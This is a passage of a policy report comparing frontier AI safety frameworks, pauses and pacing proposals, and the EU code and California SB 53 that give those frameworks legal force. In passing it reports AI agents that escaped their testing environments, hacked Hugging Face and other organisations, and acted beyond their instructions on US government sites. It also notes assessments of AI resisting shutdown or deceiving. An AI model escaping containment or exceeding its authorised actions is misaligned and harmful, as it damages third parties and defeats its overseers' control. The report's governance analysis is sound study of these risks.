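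Critics of the revision also make assumptions about rivals. An unconditional halt helps if competitors would follow it, if it would push governments to act, or if no careless developer is close enough for the lost time to matter. If none of these is true, the company that stops gives up its position and achieves little beyond removing its own share of the risk. A conditional promise can be a reasonable answer to this uncertainty, but rivals must be able to see whether the company is keeping it. Some laws now penalise a developer for breaching its own framework, which gives companies a new reason to prefer soft wording.

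### Pauses and delays so far

OpenAI has come closest to applying such a clause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and cited an incident in which its AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding good results, while it strengthened its safeguards.

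The pause fits the rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development. The link between the two is uncertain, because OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause and had found only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the framework, so the rule could change before training resumed.

OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Three days later, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's head of safety systems said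 the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at its tasks and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI did delay leading models for safety reasons, but it did not mention a threshold or its Preparedness Framework in the statements the two reporters quote. The delays are therefore better evidence that the company will sometimes stop than that the clause made it stop. They also followed incidents, whereas the Seoul signatories had meant to act on thresholds set in advance.

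No company is publicly known to have permanently abandoned a model because it could not bring the risk below its threshold. A company might have done so without announcing it, since the signatories did not promise to disclose such decisions.

OpenAI's leaders later said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which supports Anthropic's premise that pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage. But OpenAI paused without any agreement that others would do the same, so the disadvantage did not prevent a pause, at least a short one.

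### The turn to coordinated limits

During 2026 the leaders of the largest laboratories moved from promises about their own models to proposals for the whole industry. The Decoder reports that in June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. In September Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

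Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the most detailed plan that month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was now speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack could have happened at any frontier company. He did not propose a halt to training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, in three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
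2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take alone, and a company that takes it gives up little of its lead. It could also provide the verification that the conditional clauses lack, since resident evaluators could tell rivals and the public whether a company was keeping its word.

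In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader, although that does not make the safety argument wrong.

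On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They alleged that public support for slowing AI from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Antitrust law generally lets a company decide on its own to slow down but restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell. The subscribers therefore have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements alone are not enough.

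Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and set out how companies could hold safety talks until Washington took the lead. Washington may take some time to do so. President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

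In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's results on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on this and other measurements. A laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a given milestone.

Researchers compute perplexity by giving a model some text and recording the probability *p* it assigned to each token, or piece of a word, that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better, so companies would agree not to go below a certain number. They would also have to test on the same text and count in the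 same units.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but going beyond each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the two did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

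Like the Seoul clause, the proposal sets a threshold that a company may not cross without safeguards, but all companies would share one threshold instead of each setting its own. A company could then no longer use a rival's looser threshold as an excuse. Judging the safeguards would remain difficult, and without an outside judge each company would still judge its own.

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which it published its own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that loss measures.

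The last objection is serious because the run that OpenAI paused in August was a reinforcement learning run, which a limit on loss alone would not have stopped. Pachocki had allowed for other measurements, so the two companies may largely agree, but neither has named a number that would require it to stop.

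## Company safety frameworks in EU and California law

While the laboratories were debating shared limits, their existing safety frameworks already had legal weight in the EU and California. In the EU, a framework is part of the standard way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and penalizes those that don't.

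### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Every provider of one must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds four duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely across the EU. Their providers must:

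- evaluate the model, including by attacking it
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

Safety frameworks come from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Article 55 does not mention them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the chapter as independent experts appointed by the Commission. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text of July 2025 with a statement from the chairs. The chairs had worked for nine months, through several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other experts, and had assumed that the chapter would apply to only five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models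 might pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission adjusted it.

Signing the code is optional, and providers may show compliance in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

A signatory has to put much more into its framework than the Seoul text asked for:

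- **Tiers.** For each main risk it sets measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.
- **Acceptable risk.** It justifies its criteria for calling a risk acceptable and adds a safety margin, for instance in case its tests failed to bring out a model's full abilities.
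- **Four compulsory subjects.** It always assesses weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which few company frameworks list separately.
- **The decision.** It continues developing, selling or using the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

The code also requires the company to finish its framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, within five business days of finishing it. The company must report on each model by the day of release, although the AI Office may allow 15 more business days. At least once a year, the company must review whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. Every revision needs a changelog.

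CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. But it is weaker than the Seoul commitments on publication, because signatories publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The main reader of the frameworks is now a regulator, who can ask for more, and the public may see less.

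### Commitment 8 and who is responsible

In Seoul, the companies promised to assign roles and enough resources for managing risk. Commitment 8 of the EU code divides this work into four responsibilities and describes an acceptable arrangement for each.

| Responsibility | Task | Arrangement the code accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A board committee or an independent council |
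| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Assess risks and check how the owners manage them | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside auditors where appropriate |

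A company that adopts all four arrangements, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have a clear enough system. A company that organises itself differently has to show that its system is clear enough. Smaller companies may give some of these tasks to individuals. The company must also provide staff, money, information and computing power for the work, and promote a healthy "risk culture". Signs of a healthy culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who report concerns to the authorities.

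The third row matters most because the executive who wants to launch a product is no longer the only one judging whether it is safe. Few companies had promised anything like this. In SaferAI's scoring of the twelve frameworks, described in full in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%. Only Anthropic documented a similar position in detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The drafters went beyond existing company practice and borrowed from banking and other industries with a longer history of managing risk.

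The AI Office can check most of this from an organisation chart, job descriptions and a budget. It would find it much harder to tell whether a chief executive listens to the risk officer, and Commitment 8 gives nobody a veto over a release. The wording was also unclear enough that in October, 15 months after the code, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which contains a legal analysis, priorities and a detailed checklist.

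### Who signed

In August, the European Commission (2025) published its first list of signatories, which included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. Google signed despite fearing that the rules could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has the same duties under Article 55, but it must convince the Commission that its own way of meeting them is adequate.

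Mistral signed the EU code but had published no framework under the Seoul commitments by June 2026. If any of its models counts as having systemic risk, the AI Office should hold a framework that the public has not seen.

### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliated companies, must have a safety framework.

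Under California's *SB 53*, a large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and risks from its internal use of its models. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. Publishing a model card late, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be hard to defend, although Google could still argue that an "experimental" release was mainly for evaluation, which the law does not count as deployment.

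SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

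Late amendments weakened California's bill. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from whistleblower protection, and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The amended bill requires companies to give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of models they use internally, instead of disclosing the assessments publicly. Several kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

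| | Seoul commitments | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set them for intolerable risk | Measurable tiers, one not yet reached | Describe how the company sets them |
| If safeguards fall short | Do not develop or deploy | Do not proceed | Do what the framework provides |
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office | The public |
| Later changes | Explain them publicly | Changelog and yearly review | Publish with reasons within 30 days |
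| Incidents | No reporting duty | Report in two to 15 days | Report in 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU penalty is for breaching the AI Act, since the code itself is voluntary.

### New York and the federal government

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York was the first to follow, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

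Federal politicians have tried to stop such laws. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration found too onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the threat to these laws depends on a court or on Congress. California was still working out how to implement SB 53 in November 2026, when Ziosi (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices would affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

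### How far the laws come from the voluntary texts

The Seoul commitments did not influence the AI Act. EU governments gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that Britain and South Korea announced the commitments.

Its connection with the Hiroshima code is much closer. Recital 110 of the Act attributes its list of systemic risks to "international approaches" without naming any. The list follows the Hiroshima code almost phrase by phrase, including a passage on "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" in cyberattacks. It is unclear which text borrowed from the other, because the Commission worked on both and the White House pledges had much the same wording. By the strict test this is a resemblance, though one of the strongest in the chain.

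The EU code of practice takes its four compulsory risks from the same recital, and again cites international approaches in general without naming Seoul or Hiroshima. The idea of a framework with thresholds and a rule for halting closely resembles the Seoul text, and the most likely common source is company practice. The code defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of the most advanced models accept as best at a given time, so company practice can continue to change what the code requires.

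California's legislature cited company practice in its findings, writing that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily as an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. It did not cite the Seoul summit, so Seoul's influence on the law was indirect, through the nine companies that published frameworks afterward.

### Two sentences in front of a regulator

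Anthropic's 2026 policy has a precise schedule for publishing risk reports, one every three to six months. Google DeepMind's framework leaves the company more discretion, with a response to a dangerous capability that "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold, as quoted by METR. To see what EU and California law each add, suppose that Anthropic lets eight months pass between reports and that Google releases a model above a threshold without any hold.

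California's attorney general could prove the first breach with two publication dates. Anthropic's only defence would be that it had already changed the interval, which is lawful if it publishes the change and its reasons in time. Google would not breach its sentence whether or not it paused, because it wrote only that it "may" pause. To act against Google, the attorney general would need another ground, such as a different sentence in the framework or a misleading statement about the model's risks.

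The first case would be harder for the Commission than it might seem, because breaking a framework or the code is not itself an infringement of the AI Act. The Commission would have to show that the gap left Anthropic's risk assessment inadequate under Article 55. The code would help somewhat, because it requires signatories to update the report on their most capable model at least every six months and to record each failure to follow their framework.

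The EU regime is stronger in the second case. Google signed the code, so it must proceed only if the risks are acceptable, despite the word "may" in its framework. The AI Office could demand Google's detailed justification, ask for samples of test results and run its own evaluation of the model. But Google chose the criteria for acceptable risk, so unless it broke them, experts on both sides would dispute whether they were reasonable.

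Many important sentences fall between these two. For example, OpenAI's rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a "High" model before release is firm, but its standard is loose. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation under SB 53 "remains legally unclear", and a court would probably have to decide whether a company had violated a rule like this one.

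### Enforcement so far

The EU duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55, and that the office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

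The first serious test concerns the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and hacked other organisations. In September a Commission spokesperson warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission asked the two companies for details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and changes the companies had made to their safety practices. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, though formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

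The Act exempts research, and lawyers quoted in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) dispute that it covers these incidents, which happened during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Both companies signed the code, which covers development before release, but the Commission would have to rely on the Act to fine them, and a voluntary code cannot extend what the Act covers.

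California's SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, and Wiener called that omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The late amendment on actual harm is probably part of the reason, because nobody was hurt. The EU code, by contrast, calls for a report within five days when a signatory's model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

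Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards". OpenAI had previously opposed the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Attorney General Rob Bonta nonetheless opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit's claims include deception and public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*,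 2026), both of which are much older legal concepts than SB 53. If the deception claim succeeds, what a company has published about its safety could create liability even where the framework law does not apply.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A company that can be fined for breaking its own safety framework has a reason to promise less in it. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, which limits what a regulator can verify. They also found that some companies had weakened their promises over time without a clear justification.

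SB 53 cannot have caused all of the changes to companies' halting clauses, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI softened theirs months before Newsom signed it. Anthropic softened its clause after the law took effect, but gave competition as the reason. The law's $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that must have a framework. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million. Embarrassment is probably a stronger incentive than the California penalty. The state makes a company publish and explain any weakening of its framework, which can discourage companies both from weakening their commitments and from making strong ones in the first place.

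The EU code partly addresses the worry by setting minimum content. A signatory cannot omit measurable tiers, a named risk executive (or a defensible alternative) or the rule on unacceptable risk. But companies still choose the tiers, and the word "appropriate" appears throughout the code, although the glossary defines it fairly strictly as "suitable and necessary". Uuk reports an open letter from three civil society groups arguing that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. In 2025, the code's chairs had asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit alone.

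Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views on how much the European minimum helps people elsewhere. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give detailed documents only to Europe, since paperwork is cheap compared with training. The other is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. There is some convergence in drafting, since METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53. However, a company may lawfully give the AI Office a demanding framework and publish a looser one in California, provided the published version covers the ten subjects. The attorney general can hold the company only to the version it published.

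## What the ten cases have in common and where they differ

The table grades each link between a voluntary text and the later rule as cited, acknowledged or resembling. Its last column, the main loss, is a matter of judgement.

| Case | Source text and link | Who rewrote it | Result | Who checks | Consequence of failure | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National law and policy | OECD AI Principles (acknowledged for the definition, cited for the 2026 guidance) | Legislatures and the OECD | A legal definition of AI; six steps of due diligence | Courts; National Contact Points | Under the guidance, a published finding | The values, which do not travel with the definition |
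| AI Verify | OECD and EU principles (acknowledged) | Two Singaporean agencies | About 110 voluntary checks | The company or an outside assessor | None | A heading for human rights and democracy |
| US federal rules | OECD AI Principles (resembling) | The White House | Inventories, seven practices, four vendor documents | Agency officials; congressional auditors | The agency stops using the AI or ends the contract | Notice to people whom a decision harms |
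| Australia's guardrails | OECD AI Principles (resembling); Bletchley (cited for a general approach) | The industry department and the National AI Centre | Six voluntary practices | Nobody | None | The plan for binding duties |
| Hiroshima questionnaire | Hiroshima code (cited) | The OECD, with governments and companies | Voluntary public answers to 31 questions | Nobody | None | The instruction to act, since "no" is a complete answer |
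| Japan's procurement guideline | Hiroshima code (cited as background) | The Digital Agency and two ministries | Check sheets of 33 and nine items | The ministry that is buying | A lost bid or a breach of contract | Public reports on models |
| Government testing | Bletchley Declaration (cited for the scientific report, unproven for the tests) | AI safety institutes | Voluntary tests of models | The institutes | None | Fairness and human rights |
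| Company safety frameworks | Seoul commitments (acknowledged) | Twelve companies | A published framework | Researchers and campaigners | Criticism | A stated limit on acceptable risk |
| The promise to halt | Seoul commitments (three of the four companies had a clause earlier) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | Mostly conditional clauses | The company | Criticism, and possible penalties in California | A promise that holds whatever rivals do |
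| EU code and SB 53 | Hiroshima code and Seoul commitments (resembling) | Experts appointed by the Commission; California's legislature | Minimum content for frameworks in the EU; a duty to follow them in California | The AI Office; the attorney general | Fines | In the EU, public access to the full framework |

The rules with the clearest link to a voluntary text tend to have the weakest consequences. The OECD cites the Hiroshima code throughout its questionnaire, but companies can ignore the questionnaire without penalty. The EU and California can fine developers, but their rules only resemble the Hiroshima and Seoul texts. One likely reason is that the OECD needed the code as its mandate to question companies, while a legislature has its own authority and gains little by citing a declaration. Ten chosen cases cannot establish a general rule, and Japan is a partial exception because its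 guideline cites the code and bidders can lose contracts under the guideline.

In most cases, the officials who rewrote the principle as requirements specified the required paperwork but left the hardest judgement to the organisation being overseen. A Singaporean lender chooses its own measure of fairness, an American agency decides which of its uses are "high-impact", and a developer that signed the EU code sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The American rule on "unbiased" models is an exception because the buyer judges whether the vendor's model is neutral.

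### How transparency changed its readers

All ten cases include some version of transparency, so it is the easiest value to trace across them. The OECD meant its transparency value largely for people an algorithm has turned down, for example for a loan or a public benefit.

| Text | Who gets the information | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| OECD value, 2019 | People affected by AI | That AI was involved, and enough to challenge the decision |
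| AI Verify | Managers and business partners | The same, if the company carries out that check |
| US rules, 2024 | The person affected | That AI played a part in a decision that harmed her |
| US rules, since 2025 | The agency, and the public through inventories | At most, that the agency uses such a system |
| Australian privacy law, from 10 December 2026 | Readers of a privacy policy | That the company makes such decisions, but nothing about hers |
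| Hiroshima questionnaire | Anyone who visits the OECD's website | How the developer says it publishes information |
| Japan's check sheets | The ministry that is buying | Nothing about the decision |
| Seoul frameworks | Governments, researchers and the press | Nothing |
| EU code | The AI Office | Nothing |

Giving the information to buyers and regulators instead of the applicant made the duty easier to enforce. A regulator or buyer can read a technical document and punish or reject the supplier, which a rejected applicant can rarely do. The developer of a general-purpose model also does not know who the applicant is, because a bank or software company stands between them.

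Documents for experts can also contain facts that an affected person could never discover alone. In the lending example from Singapore, no single applicant could have noticed that the model approved one group far more often than the other. A regulator that had the approval rates might protect applicants better than a notice would. But the regulator has to ask for those rates, and the documents that companies write under the Seoul commitments and the EU code are about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

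The law still protects some of her interests. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk uses, including credit scoring, a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system. Voluntary advice can sometimes lead companies to give a simpler form of notice. An expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues that the national consumer agency had recommended transparency about AI, that industry resisted at first, and that chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI.

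### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most of the ten cases come from a few governments. An August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues covered 20 jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Kenya, Peru and the EU. None hosts a frontier developer, which the researchers defined as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Outside estimates put Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below that threshold.

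Five researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills in their original form. They extracted every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search of one area found nothing, they recorded an absence. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents and confirmed 205 absences. A language model proposed most of the codings, a researcher checked each against the source, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

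Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, together more than half, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Even binding provisions often place no duty on the developer. Britain's 12 are all in its laws on online safety and on crime and policing, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

The researchers conclude that duties mostly fall on deployers, government buyers, online platforms and firms that already have a supervisor. Their counts support a milder version of this, with 43 evaluation provisions falling on deployers and 40 on providers. The contrast is sharper in single-sector rules, such as those for finance or health. The enforceable provisions in those rules all concern systems already running inside a supervised organisation, and the four provisions that require or recommend evaluating the model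 itself are unenforceable.

Governments without a frontier developer have a practical reason to regulate this way, because they cannot license or tax a company in California but can instruct their own agencies and banks. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, issued AI guidance that is formally non-binding, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. In Australia, the state of New South Wales requires its agencies to use a framework for assessing whether an AI system resists being shut down or shows signs of deception. The federal government has no comparable rule for private companies.

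However, a borrowed regime covers only the events it was built for. If banks must report data breaches, outages and suspicious transactions, a serious AI failure that involves none of these may go unreported. Only three provisions in the collection state both a deadline for reporting an incident and a penalty for not doing so. Two are in EU law and one is a Brazilian rule for courts.

The paper identifies 136 evaluation provisions in 16 jurisdictions, six of them in binding law. In 90 of the 136, the organisation can assess itself. The abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the paper's analysis counts Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI Framework Act as such a duty, alongside Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. It is safer to say that only the EU and South Korea have one.

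Their thresholds also differ. South Korea's is ten times the EU's, so a model that falls between the two meets only the EU's. South Korea also sets two further conditions.

The four areas and the definitions come partly from the AI Act, which, as the researchers acknowledge, accounts for some of the EU's lead. The number of provisions also measures how much a government has written, which is a poor guide to how strict it is. The mapping excludes company pledges and court rulings, so it does not cover the Seoul frameworks.

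### Principles without a profession

Scholars have offered several explanations of why principles change, or fail to change, what organisations do. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine, because the principles of AI ethics closely resemble those of medical ethics. He found that AI development lacks four things that make principles work for doctors:

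- **A common aim.** Doctors share the goal of the patient's health and owe legal duties to the patient. A company's main legal duty is to its shareholders.
- **A professional history.** Medicine has developed norms for a good doctor over centuries, often after scandals. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable account of a good developer.
- **Proven methods.** Ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies turn medical principles into daily rules.
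- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. A software engineer usually needs no licence.

He adds that words such as "fairness" are "essentially contested concepts", which people can reasonably interpret in conflicting ways. Governments can agree on the word because they have not settled its meaning. Their disagreements appear when someone turns the principle into a norm and the norm into a design requirement. Each of these steps needs its own justification, because agreement on the principle does not imply agreement on the details.

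AI Verify fits this argument because IMDA's principle of fairness allows at least two tests that give opposite results for the same lending model, and no professional body tells the lender which one to use.

The Seoul frameworks count against a strict reading of Mittelstadt. No licence, law or professional body required them, yet nine more companies published one within about ten months of the summit. A precise promise with a date can evidently change some behaviour even without professional duties. But publishing a document is a small part of how a company behaves, and Mittelstadt cites research showing that a code of ethics affects unethical behaviour only when organisations build it into their culture and enforce it. Japan's ministries can do some of that enforcing by rejecting a bid, so they partly substitute for a licensing board.

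Mittelstadt also wrote that a principled approach could be judged successful if it led to regulation with clear duties to users and to the people whose data a system uses. The EU and California have since added some of the enforcement that he found missing, but under their rules for frontier models, developers answer mainly to a regulator. None of the ten cases includes his proposal to license developers of high-risk AI. Singapore's accreditation scheme comes closest, but it covers testing firms.

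### Adopting the form and leaving the practice

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why many organisations have departments and policies that seem to have little effect on their work. Society regards certain structures as proper, so an organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they make it more effective. Because the official rules often clash with daily work, organisations let the two drift apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, and keep inspection minimal or ceremonial. Accrediting bodies and government agencies also accept credentials at face value because it is easier than checking the work.

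By 2023 most American agencies had AI inventories, but gaps and errors meant that many lacked the reliable record of their AI systems that the inventories were supposed to provide.

Direct evidence from inside companies is rare. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. The start-up was certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, but certification did not automatically make developers aware of what the AI Act requires of a particular product. In a workshop on 14 requirements from the Act, the developers prioritized those that helped users or their own work, and regarded the ones meant for verification as box-ticking. The study covers one small company whose products were not high-risk under the Act, and one of the researchers was also the company's AI governance officer. If the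 same attitude is common elsewhere, redirecting transparency from users to regulators makes superficial compliance more likely.

Large companies face the same problem between headquarters and local units. The multinational that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied had a charter on fairness, explainability and privacy for all its business units. In 2024 the company was still working out how to check centrally whether the units complied.

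Decoupling explains the promise to halt development less well than it explains any other case. A company that can adopt a rule and ignore it has no reason to change the rule. Anthropic could have kept its unconditional promise to pause and quietly continued training, but it rewrote the promise in public and accepted the criticism. Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests a reason. They noted that outsiders gain rights to inspect an organisation when they can easily judge its output, and the organisation then has to keep its structure and work aligned. Everyone can see when a company releases a model, so a broken promise not to release one is easier to notice than an inactive ethics committee. The companies brought their promises closer to their conduct by weakening the promises.

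### Companies shaping the law

The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues argue in *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999) that companies help to decide what the law means, rather than only reacting to it. When a law is vague, companies and the professions that advise them work out what a reasonable response looks like, often by copying the forms of public law. Courts then come to accept those responses as compliance.

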